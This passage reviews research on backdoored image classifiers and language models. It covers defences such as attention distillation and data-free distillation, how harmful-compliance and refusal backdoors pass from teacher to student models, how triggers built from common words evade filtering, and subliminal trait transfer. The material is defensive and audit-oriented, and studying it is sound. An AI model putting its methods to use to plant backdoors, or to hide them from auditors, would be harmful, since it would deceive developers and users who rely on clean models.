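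Min and colleagues' explanation concerns the features that the network computes just before its final layer, which they plotted for the Blended attack. When the attacker had poisoned 10% of the images, the triggered images formed a separate cluster, and retraining the final layer alone detached that cluster from the attacker's label. At 1%, the triggered images were mixed in with genuine images of the target class, and the final layer couldn't separate them. To force the features to change, they replaced the final layer with a random one, froze it and retrained everything before it. This reduced the average attack success rate at the low poisoning rates to 15.11% and lowered accuracy by about three points.

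Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD in *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of attacks and defences. As the share of poisoned images grew, the attack success rate after each defence first rose and then fell sharply. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a network only when it still makes mistakes on the clean images. Before the defence, the network in one example classified 99% of the clean images correctly with 5% of the training data poisoned, but only 92% with 10% poisoned.

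Both explanations suggest a problem for NAD, because its teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student. If fine-tuning barely changes the network, the teacher is close to the untreated backdoored network, which Li and colleagues found nearly useless as a teacher. An attacker may therefore defeat NAD just by poisoning less of the training data, without knowing anything about attention maps.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

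*SoK* tested 16 defences, including NAD, with between 0.5% and 20% of the training data poisoned. NAD was one of the two best on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, but it left an attack success rate of around 25% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it severely damaged accuracy with every network architecture. This matters because more than 73% of the surveyed defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet.

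In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) used the BackdoorBench software to re-run fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack success rate was at most 5%. All three methods removed BadNets in 11 out of 11 repetitions. Against four attacks whose triggers spread faintly over the whole image, including Blended and Refool, the three methods together succeeded in 1 of 69 attempts.

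Li and colleagues had reported rates of 4.04% for NAD against Blend and 3.18% against Refool, both of which would have passed this threshold. However, they used different networks and adjusted the loss weight to each attack. The count also doesn't show how close each failure was to the threshold, since rates of 6% and 90% both count as failures.

Removal also depended on how the attacker trained the network. Xu and colleagues trained one set of BadNets networks with a learning rate that gradually falls and another with a constant one. The learning rate is the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights. The three methods removed the backdoor in all 33 attempts on the first set but only 15 of 33 on the second. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' explanation, because the networks trained at the constant rate were less accurate, so fine-tuning should have had more to correct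 in them and removed the backdoor more easily.

Xu and colleagues also tested their own set-up, with a different network and 5% of the data poisoned. In that test, NAD left a higher attack success rate than plain fine-tuning did. The table gives the direct comparisons, with all figures in per cent.

| Experiment | Attacks | Poisoned data | After fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average of six | 5–10 | 37.4 | 7.2 |
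| Xia and colleagues | Average of six | 8–20 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, BackdoorBench | BadNets | 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, own set-up | BadNets | 5 | 37 | 48 |

NAD's large advantage over fine-tuning appears only in the original paper. In the BackdoorBench runs, where both methods removed BadNets, NAD lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and fine-tuning by 1.0. ARGD has had less scrutiny, as it is not among the 32 defences in BackdoorBench or the 16 in *SoK*.

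## Can a student learn a classifier's skills without its backdoor?

Neural Attention Distillation repairs a suspicious network by training it further. A defender can instead leave that network unchanged and train a student to copy only its predictions. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* for defenders who have a few thousand clean images but no labels for them.

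If none of the defender's images contain the trigger, the teacher's predictions on them should reflect its ordinary skill and not the backdoor. The student is trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the teacher's, without using labels. The images don't have to belong to any of the teacher's classes, because a ten-class classifier outputs ten probabilities for any image.

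Leaving the trigger out of the training data may keep the student from learning the backdoor, even though Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s it had never seen. A 3 shares its curves with other digits, while most triggers have little in common with ordinary photographs. A checkerboard in the corner has no bearing on whether an animal looks more like a cat or a dog, so the teacher's probabilities for clean animal photos should contain little information about it.

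### A student that keeps most of the teacher's weights

Pang and colleagues start the student as a copy of the teacher, with about 20% of the weights replaced by random numbers. In ResNet-18, the image classifier they used, the share rises from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last blocks, which hold most of the weights. They chose this pattern after re-randomising one part of the network at a time. Damage to early layers mixed up the clean classes, while damage to later layers kept them apart and partly broke the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. Lee and colleagues later used a similar step in unlearning, partly damaging a copy of a language model's weights before repairing it by distillation.

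On CIFAR-10, the rising shares left an attack success rate of 3.74% and an accuracy of 91.59%. Spreading the same amount of damage evenly made little difference (3.87% and 91.39%). Concentrating it in the early layers reduced the attack success rate to 2.11%, but accuracy fell to 86.30%.

### Results with familiar images

Pang and colleagues trained 14 backdoored networks for each of six attacks and gave every defence 2,500 clean images. Every defence except distillation also used the images' labels. One of these, adversarial neuron pruning, deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. The table gives percentages averaged over the six attacks.

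| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.18 | 92.74 | 97.48 | 97.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 21.31 | 91.98 | 54.87 | 99.81 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 11.26 | 91.82 | 31.83 | 99.83 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.56 | 90.14 | 16.29 | 95.84 |
| Distillation without labels | 3.74 | 91.59 | 0.54 | 97.05 |

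On CIFAR-10, the advantage of distillation without labels over Neural Attention Distillation comes entirely from the clean-label attack, in which the attacker leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct. That attack still succeeded 52.74% of the time after Neural Attention Distillation, compared with 1.81% after distillation without labels. Neural Attention Distillation did slightly better on the other five attacks, with an average attack success rate of 3.0% compared with 4.1%.

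The new method did worse when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. When 20% of the images carried a BadNets trigger instead of 10%, the attack success rate after distillation rose from 3.0% to 19.3%, compared with 1.6% for Neural Attention Distillation at the higher poisoning rate. Pang and colleagues suggest that so many false labels for one class bias the teacher towards that class in general, and that the student copies this bias, which would mean that part of the backdoor's effect can pass to the student through clean images.

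### Results with unrelated images

Pang and colleagues also tried to clean CIFAR-10 classifiers with images from other collections. They used 2,500 traffic signs from GTSRB, 2,500 photographs of many everyday subjects from Tiny-ImageNet, and a more varied set of 20,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. The table shows attack success rates after distillation, with accuracy in the last row, all in per cent.

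| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.00 | 11.30 | 4.47 | 3.03 |
| Blended (faint noise) | 4.90 | 6.68 | 61.75 | 11.87 |
| Input-aware (trigger differs for each image) | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Clean-label | 1.81 | 3.49 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| SIG (faint stripes) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 14.58 | 17.79 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 9.86 | 83.89 | 7.62 | 22.60 |
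| Accuracy | 91.59 | 82.59 | 91.06 | 91.99 |

A student trained only on traffic signs still classified more than 80% of the animals and vehicles correctly, though it started with most of the teacher's weights.

The two large failures depended on the combination of images and trigger. Traffic signs failed against WaNet but worked against Blended, and Tiny-ImageNet did the reverse. Pang and colleagues suspect that some of the images resemble the triggers. The simple circles and triangles of traffic signs may set off WaNet's warping backdoor, and internet photographs may contain faint noise similar to the Blended trigger. If so, the teacher should assign unusually many of these images to the attacker's class, which would be easy to check by counting them.

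A surviving backdoor could also come from the 80% of the weights that the student kept, but several results suggest that it comes from the teacher's answers. When Pang and colleagues used more Tiny-ImageNet photographs, the Blended, SIG and WaNet backdoors became stronger. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 images also raised WaNet's success rate from 9.86% to 16.67%. More clean training should weaken a backdoor left in the weights, but it also gives the student more of the teacher's answers to copy.

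With the original 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, WaNet's rate fell to 3.16% when the student learned only the teacher's most likely class for each image. This suggests that some of the backdoor had passed through the teacher's probabilities for the other classes. But the same change raised Blended's rate on Tiny-ImageNet to 69.48%.

### A generator that finds the trigger

Some defenders have no images. Data-free distillation uses synthetic images instead, often from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. In adversarial distillation, the generator learns to produce images on which the teacher's and student's outputs differ, and the student learns to match the teacher on them. As the student improves on one kind of image, the generator shifts to another, so the student should eventually match the teacher on every kind of image.

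"Everywhere" includes images with the trigger, and *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains why the generator tends to find them. Suppose the teacher has a backdoor that makes it classify every triggered image as a truck, and the student has no backdoor. The table shows invented probabilities for a photograph of a deer.

| | Deer | Truck | Anything else | Divergence from teacher to student |
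|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, with or without the trigger | 90% | 1% | 9% | |
| Teacher, without the trigger | 97% | 1% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Teacher, with the trigger | 1% | 98% | 1% | 4.43 |

The disagreement between student and teacher is about a hundred times larger when an image contains the trigger. Training a generator to maximise disagreement therefore strongly favours images containing something like the trigger, even though the generator has no examples of it. The student then learns to label these images "truck", because it is trained to match the teacher.

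*DHBE* (data-free holistic backdoor erasing; Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested adversarial distillation on many triggers. Afterwards, the attack still worked on an average of 50% of triggered images, but this rate varied unpredictably between triggers and was as high as 98% for some.

### Training the student to ignore small patches

DHBE adds a second generator, which produces small patches instead of whole images. The method pastes each patch at a random position on a synthetic image and penalises the student if its logits change:

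$$\mathcal{L}_S = \|T(x) - S(x)\|_1 + \lambda\,\|S(x) - S(x+p)\|_1$$

Here $T$ and $S$ are the logits of the teacher and student, $x$ is a synthetic image and $p$ is a patch. $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences, and $\lambda$, which was 0.1 in the experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. The image generator is trained to increase the first term and the patch generator to increase the second, while the student is trained to reduce both. If the student starts to respond to a patch, the patch generator can find it and the penalty trains the response away, so the defender doesn't need to know the real trigger.

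This penalty should do little harm to ordinary skills if real differences between classes are much larger than a patch. With each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, Yan and colleagues estimated how much an image's values must change in total to turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. The estimate for the closest pair, cats and dogs, was about 283. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels with three colour channels can change an image by at most 75.

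The tests covered three attacks, each with square triggers of three sizes up to 5 × 5 pixels. On CIFAR-10, DHBE reduced the average attack success rate from 87.31% to 1.59%, while accuracy fell only from 94.95% to 94.27%. Neural Attention Distillation, which used 2,000 real images, reduced the attack success rate to 3.60% and accuracy to 90.62%. DHBE lost more accuracy on harder tasks. On Mini-ImageNet with the 5 × 5 trigger, accuracy fell from 68.51% to 64.29%.

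Yan and colleagues also pasted the same BadNets trigger onto each test image several times, to see whether a weakened backdoor would respond to a stronger signal. With nine copies, the attack's average success rate rose from 3.57% to 62.24% after Neural Attention Distillation, and from 0.05% to 1.20% after DHBE. Much of a backdoor can therefore remain even when a single trigger rarely works.

The second term of the loss may not be the only reason DHBE works. With $\lambda$ at zero, DHBE still reduced the success rate of one backdoor from 100% to 8.9%. The student still processed the patched images in that experiment, which altered the running statistics it uses to rescale its activations. Yan and colleagues believe this weakened its response to the trigger.

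The reasoning also applies less well to triggers that cover the whole image. By the same measure, a Blended trigger at the 20% opacity that Pang and colleagues used could change a CIFAR-10 image by up to 614, which is more than the distance between cats and dogs. A student that ignored all changes of that size might not be able to tell the classes apart.

### Does coverage decide what the student inherits?

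Pang and colleagues' student mostly lost the backdoor when it copied the teacher on clean images, while students that had to match the teacher everywhere often had it. This may be because a student inherits whatever the teacher does on the inputs that the distillation data cover. But the two methods differ in other ways, including their starting weights. DHBE's student begins as an exact copy of the backdoored teacher. If the students in the test without the penalty did too, some of their backdoors may have come from those starting weights rather than from training on the synthetic images.

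Hong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by varying the data used to distill ten CIFAR-10 teachers with different backdoors. None of the backdoors reached the student when they used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. When they tried three data-free methods instead, between three and eight of the ten backdoors transferred, depending on the method, each with a success rate above 90%.

They also found signs of triggers in the synthetic images. They shuffled the channels in the teacher's last layers, which ruins most ordinary predictions but often leaves a backdoor working, because the backdoor depends on only a few channels. Some of the synthetic images kept their predicted class after the shuffle, as images with a real trigger do.

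However, one of the three methods used no generator, only trigger-free patches cut from a single picture, and some backdoors still reached the student. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) takes the stricter view that a backdoor transfers only if its trigger occurs naturally in the data, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Wang and Zhao (2025) also showed in *BackWeak* that a backdoor can reach students through clean images if it slightly changes the teacher's ordinary answers. They suppose that most backdoors barely change those answers.

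Coverage therefore matters, but checking the data for triggers isn't enough. The student can learn the unwanted behaviour from any input where that behaviour affects the teacher's answer, as with the missing digits and the filtered facts. The student's other training also matters, since DHBE's student has to match the teacher everywhere too, but loses the backdoor because the patch penalty counteracts the teacher's answers on triggered images.

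### Students that copy internal features

Many distillation methods also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations, or features, which gives a backdoor another route into the student. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested feature distillation on CIFAR-100 with four teacher-student pairs. Two of the attacks, CKD and the latent backdoor attack, tie the trigger to the teacher's features so that the backdoor survives further training. In the students, CKD had a success rate of 94–96% and the latent backdoor attack 74–77%, compared with 21–24% for an attack without this design.

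Chen and colleagues found that features vary more in backdoored networks than in clean ones. Their defence, RobustKD, reduces this variance in the teacher's features and trains the student on the adjusted features. This lowered most attack success rates to below 10%, but students with an architecture similar to the teacher's kept more of the CKD backdoor. The table shows four students of the same type of teacher, a WideResNet with 5.87 million parameters.

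| Student | Parameters | CKD success after RobustKD | Latent backdoor success after RobustKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, fewer layers | 2.77 million | 13.32% | 1.61% |
| Same design, narrower layers | 1.47 million | 10.94% | 3.56% |
| Same design, fewer and narrower layers | 0.70 million | 4.32% | 2.67% |
| Different design (ResNet) | 0.86 million | 3.31% | 0.72% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a student similar to its teacher can absorb more of what the teacher knows, including whatever their defence misses. But the two students that kept the most of the CKD backdoor were also the largest, and the latent backdoor shows no such pattern. Size may be the better explanation, because with a larger teacher of another design, a WideResNet student with 5.87 million parameters kept more of the CKD backdoor (10.54%) than a student of the teacher's own design with 3.91 million (8.46%).

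### A clean teacher with poisoned data

A clean teacher doesn't guarantee a clean student either. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can't alter the teacher but can add images to the distillation data. Ordinary poisoning, which adds triggered images with false labels, worked when the student learned from the labels. It failed almost completely when the student learned only from the teacher, because a clean teacher still classifies triggered images correctly.

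The student is still vulnerable to images that the teacher gets wrong. If many of those images share a trigger, the student can learn to associate the trigger with the teacher's mistake, and will then make the same mistake on ordinary images with the trigger. In Ma and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 3–4% for students trained on clean data. It exceeded 90% for six of the eleven kinds of poisoned data, but was at most 13% for the least effective kind. In a separate test, they poisoned 10% of the images in one class, or about 1% of the training set, and the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time.

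## When does a language model's backdoor reach the student?

A student distilled from a backdoored image classifier on ordinary photographs usually doesn't acquire the backdoor, because few photographs contain the trigger. The same could be true of language models when the trigger consists of rare words. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six backdoors from earlier research.

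Each teacher was a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests containing the trigger. De Muri and colleagues distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 by matching logits on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. They then gave the students 300 harmful requests.

The students complied with at most 5.7% of the requests when the trigger was present and 1.3% to 4.3% when it was absent. The trigger added at most three percentage points, and it added nothing for three of the six backdoors. Trigger words appear in only about 1% of the Alpaca instructions, so the students had little chance to learn how the teacher reacts to them.

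Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, which worked on only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, so there was little to pass on. The sixth teacher is better evidence, because its backdoor worked 93.3% of the time, compared with 2.0% in the student.

However, backdoors with rare triggers sometimes reach the student. Mansurov and colleagues used one made-up word and two five-digit numbers as triggers, and after logit distillation their students refused between 6.5% and 46% of the requests containing them, with an average of 22%. The kind of backdoor may explain part of the difference. Chat models already refuse some requests, so learning to refuse on a trigger is probably a smaller change than learning to ignore safety training.

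### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues also found that a backdoor can transfer when its trigger consists of several words that are each common in ordinary text, even if hardly any instructions in the distillation data contain all of them.

Coverage explains this if it includes parts of the trigger as well as the whole trigger. Suppose the teacher answers in French when an instruction contains three particular words, and each word multiplies the odds of a French answer by 100. The numbers in the table are invented.

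| Trigger words in the instruction | Odds of a French answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| One | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| All three | 10 to 1 | 91% |

If an instruction contains only one of the three words, the teacher almost always answers in English, so a developer who reads the answers will notice nothing. But a student that matches the teacher's probabilities learns that this word makes French a hundred times more likely. It can learn the same about the other two words from other instructions, and will then answer in French when all three occur together. Real models may not combine the words this neatly, but the student only has to learn that each word makes the unwanted behaviour more likely.

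De Muri and colleagues tested the explanation by removing every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the trigger words and then gradually adding them back. The more of these instructions the distillation data contained, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, which were by far the most numerous.

With such a trigger, the harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama 2 worked 25.3% of the time in the student, compared with 2.0% for the strongest of the earlier backdoors. In a Llama 3.2 student, it worked 23.9% of the time. Raising the learning rate fivefold increased this to 78.9%, but the student then did much worse on a test of general knowledge. A backdoor that made the model answer in French worked 62.8% of the time in a Llama 3.2 student, which answered in French 1.9% of the time without the trigger. Backdoors also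 transferred, though usually less strongly, to students distilled on other collections of instructions, because words common in one collection often occur in the others.

The form of the teacher's answers matters here too. Mansurov and colleagues included one trigger made of common words, and their students refused 57.5% of triggered requests after logit distillation but only 1.1% after training on the teacher's written answers. (Knowledge of benchmark questions, by contrast, passed through both kinds of distillation.)

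Some of the high attack success rates are misleading because the students also complied with many harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger. One Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% of those without it. For a Mistral student, the rates were 20.7% and 21.1%, so the trigger made no difference, and the student had lost part of its safety training.

### Patterns that clean photographs already contain

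*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, an image study from October 2026, supports the same condition. It compares four backdoors with artificial triggers to two that respond to patterns already present in a few per cent of ordinary photographs. The students were trained on clean ImageNet images.

| Trigger | Attack success in the teachers | Attack success in the students |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial (four kinds) | 96–100% | Below 1% |
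| Naturally occurring (two kinds) | 99.9–100% | 95–99% |

The study also examined which network channels each backdoor relied on most. Clean photographs activated the channels for natural triggers more than those for artificial ones. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation of why some backdoors are hard to correct with clean images.

Both natural backdoors reached the student even when the distillation images didn't come from ImageNet. With photographs from another collection, the backdoors worked every time. With computer-generated images, they worked at least 94% of the time, although the student classified only about 15% of ordinary photographs correctly.

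In another test with 50 classes, leaving the attacker's target class out of the distillation images reduced the attack success rate from at least 94% to exactly zero. The study attributes this to a loss of coverage, but the natural patterns also occur in photographs of other classes, so some coverage should have remained. The rate would also be exactly zero if the student no longer had an output for the target class. The comparison between artificial and natural triggers is therefore the stronger evidence, although it covers only image models.

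### Is it still the teacher's backdoor?

These experiments kept complete triggers rare or absent in the distillation data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) deliberately included a rare trigger to study what kind of backdoor the student would have. The trigger was the string "tq", and the backdoor made the model respond with a fixed refusal sentence.

A student that refuses when a request ends in "tq" may have learned to recognise that string, or it may have learned to refuse after any strange ending. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but a student that refuses after any strange ending will also refuse many requests that no attacker has altered.

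Sumit and colleagues distilled language models from three families: Qwen2.5 from 3 billion parameters to 0.5 billion, Llama 3.2 from 3 billion to 1 billion, and Gemma 3 from 4 billion to 1 billion. In half of the experiments they put the trigger at a random place between words, and in the other half they put it at the end of the instruction. They trained three teachers for each combination of family and placement, 18 in all.

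Each student trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger, "tq". It learned from the teacher's written answers and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. After training, the researchers gave every teacher and student 120 new instructions, each in eight versions. One version contained "tq", six contained other two-letter strings such as "zx" or "qv" as controls, and one had no added string.

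They define selectivity as the refusal rate with the real trigger minus the average rate with the six control strings:

$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

Here $A$ is the refusal rate with the trigger, and $C_j$ is the rate with control string $j$. Selectivity is 1 if the model refuses every time the trigger "tq" is present and never otherwise, and 0 if it refuses equally often with every string.

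For example, the Qwen teachers with a randomly placed trigger refused 96% of instructions with "tq" and 51% of those with a control string, so their selectivity was 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so their selectivity was 0.16 − 0.19 = −0.03. Distillation reduced selectivity by 0.48. The students also refused 12% of instructions with no added string, compared with 2% for the teachers, so they had mostly learned a slight general tendency to refuse.

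The table shows the refusal rates for all six combinations, in per cent, averaged over three teachers and their students.

| Family and placement | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, controls | Student, trigger | Student, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen, at the end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 |
| Llama, at the end | 100 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 |
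| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 |
| Gemma, at the end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 |

With random placement, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, but for different reasons. The backdoor hardly reached the Qwen students. It did reach the Gemma students but became broader, with refusals after control strings rising from 14% to 26%.

When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers refused after almost any two-letter ending, while their students did so less than half the time. The Gemma teachers were already selective, and their students differed little from them. Additional students of the Qwen and Llama teachers, trained with different triggered prompts, were also all more selective than their teachers.

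### Students without a teacher

A student can be more selective than its teacher only if it learned the distinction from somewhere else. To find out how much of the distinction came from the data, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and from the fixed refusal to the 150 triggered ones. The table compares average selectivity.

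| Family and placement | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

When the trigger came at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone. They refused 87% to 93% of instructions with the trigger and were almost as selective as the distilled students. This explains why the three distilled Llama students all had a selectivity of about 0.91, although their teachers' selectivity ranged from 0.09 to 0.61.

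The Qwen student, the smallest, refused about 10% of triggered instructions without a teacher, compared with 95% after distillation. Teachers also mattered when the trigger's position was random, at least in Llama and Gemma. Sumit and colleagues suggest that 150 triggers in the same position form a consistent pattern that is easy to learn, unlike triggers in 150 different contexts. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

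For the model trained "without a teacher," the researchers supplied the refusals, as an attacker could by publishing a collection of prompts and answers. In ordinary distillation, the backdoored teacher writes those refusals, and a clean teacher would have answered the triggered prompts normally. If a developer discards a teacher they suspect is backdoored but keeps its answers, a new student can still learn the backdoor from them.

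A further experiment on the Qwen students shows that the teacher's ordinary answers also matter. Students trained only on the teacher's text, without its probabilities, refused 62% of instructions with the trigger at the end and had a selectivity of 0.40. Their 150 triggered examples contained the same refusal as in the training data of the students without a teacher, so the whole difference between the two groups must come from the 2,850 ordinary answers.

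One possible reason is that the teacher's text is easier to learn than human writing. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's answers and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human ones, so the teacher's answers may leave a small student more capacity to learn the poisoned examples. Rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style would test this. If students then learned the backdoor, the style of the ordinary answers would be enough to explain the result.

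### Where in the prompt the trigger works

The students also learned from the data which trigger position should work. Three Gemma teachers were trained with the trigger at the end. When Sumit and colleagues moved it inside the instruction, the teachers still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of the time. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those instructions, but 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. In Gemma students trained without a teacher, the trigger also worked mainly at the end.

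A test that placed the trigger only inside the instruction would therefore have shown a large drop in attack success from teacher to student, even though the student's backdoor still worked well when the trigger was at the end. The opposite mistake is less likely with Qwen and Llama, because their teachers backdoored with a trigger at the end already refused only about 10% of the time when it was elsewhere.

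### How many triggered prompts it takes

Sumit and colleagues varied the number of triggered prompts for the Qwen students. With the trigger at the end, the backdoor appeared suddenly, as the refusal rate on triggered instructions jumped from 7% after 60 such prompts to 95% after 150, then reached 98% after 300. With the trigger placed at random, the refusal rate rose to 35% after 300 triggered prompts, but it also rose to 34% for control strings, so the students had still not learned to recognise the trigger.

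Each student had 3,000 prompts, so the number of triggered prompts and their share rose together. If the number matters more than the share, 150 triggered prompts could be enough in a much larger collection, where they would be harder to find. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* that on-policy distillation could pass on a backdoor when only one prompt in 200 contained the trigger, and did so more strongly than sequence or ordinary logit distillation.

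When Sumit and colleagues removed all triggered prompts, the backdoor seemed to disappear. Students in all three families refused at most 2.4% of instructions containing the trigger, and their selectivity was within 0.004 of zero. This agrees with De Muri and colleagues' results for rare triggers but not with those of Mansurov and colleagues, whose students also learned from ordinary prompts and the teacher's probabilities.

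Scoring may explain part of the difference. Sumit and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with the exact sentence that the teacher had learned. Mansurov and colleagues first used a similar test, which gave 0% for every student. When another language model judged the answers, it found that one of those students refused 85.5% of triggered requests. The first test had missed these refusals because the student phrased them in its own words.

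Exact matching is reasonable for students that have seen the teacher's refusal 150 times. Students that have seen no triggered prompts are much more likely to phrase a refusal differently, so some transfer could have gone undetected despite the zero result. A second scoring of the distilled students in the main experiments ignored case, spacing and punctuation, but it would still miss a refusal with different wording. Running a judge over the stored answers would show whether the two studies' results conflict.

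### What an audit has to distinguish

A developer should respond differently to each of three outcomes: a low attack success rate, a broader trigger, and a backdoor learned from the data.

A low rate can mean that the backdoor didn't transfer, as in the Qwen students with a randomly placed trigger. It can also mean that the auditor put the trigger in the wrong place or searched for the wrong words in the answer. Before accepting a low rate, the auditor should try several positions and have a judge identify refusals by their meaning.

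A broader trigger harms people who don't know about the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues also trained Qwen teachers to refuse when an instruction ended with "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." Students distilled from these teachers still refused at least 95% of the time after this sentence. But after harmless requests for a clear, concise or step-by-step answer, the teachers refused about 7% of the time and the students 27%. Measuring only how often the intended trigger worked would have missed this increase and made the backdoor look slightly weaker in the students than in the teachers.

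If the student learned the backdoor from the data, choosing a better teacher may not remove it. A developer can check for this by training a student on the same prompts and answers without a teacher, as Sumit and colleagues recommend. If that student has the backdoor, the developer needs to clean the data. This comparison takes little compute for a model with a billion parameters, but the dataset must already include answers.

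Auditors rarely know the trigger, which is the main practical difficulty. Without it, they can't calculate selectivity, but they can still add random strings to ordinary requests and see whether the model starts to refuse. This would have exposed the Llama teachers with a trigger at the end, which refused after 71% of such strings. Distillation made the backdoor harder to find but not much weaker, since the students of these teachers refused after only 6% of random strings, while the real trigger still worked on them 97% of the time.

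## Can a trait pass through data that has nothing to do with it?

A student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers and trained another copy of the model on the lists. The copy then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. Distilling only on data unrelated to an unwanted behaviour can therefore still pass that behaviour to the student.

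### Owls in lists of numbers

The experiment has five steps, which later studies mostly repeat:

1. Give a chat model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before every conversation, such as "You love owls". This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short sequences such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with up to ten more numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
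4. Fine-tune the same model, without the system prompt, on the remaining lists. Many studies use about 10,000.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The size of the effect varies widely. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. Two students that differed only in how they were fine-tuned named the cat 87% and 3% of the time.

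Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of the teacher's answers, which kept every number but destroyed the order. Much less of the teacher's preference then reached the student, so the signal isn't always a matter of which numbers the teacher favours.

They also found that a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Beyond Owls* reports that a skill also failed to pass between model families. Its teacher, a Qwen model, had learned to count letters in lists of words. A student built from the same model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, while a control student, trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model, scored 26.6%. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its own control. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to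 80.9%. If the answers had contained readable hints about counting letters, Nemotron should have improved too.

### One small step from the same weights

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights and takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs also moves towards the teacher's trait, whatever inputs it trains on.

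The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $L$ a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one small training step of size $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon d, \qquad d = -\nabla L(\theta_0)$$

This step also changes the teacher's output on an unrelated input $x$, by about $\varepsilon J(x)d$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The student now takes a step of size $\eta$ to reproduce that change:

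$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\varepsilon\, J(x)^{\top} J(x)\, d$$

The effect of the student's step on the trait loss is then

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta\theta_S = -\eta\,\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\,d\|^2 \le 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to a first approximation the step never makes the student less like the teacher in this respect.

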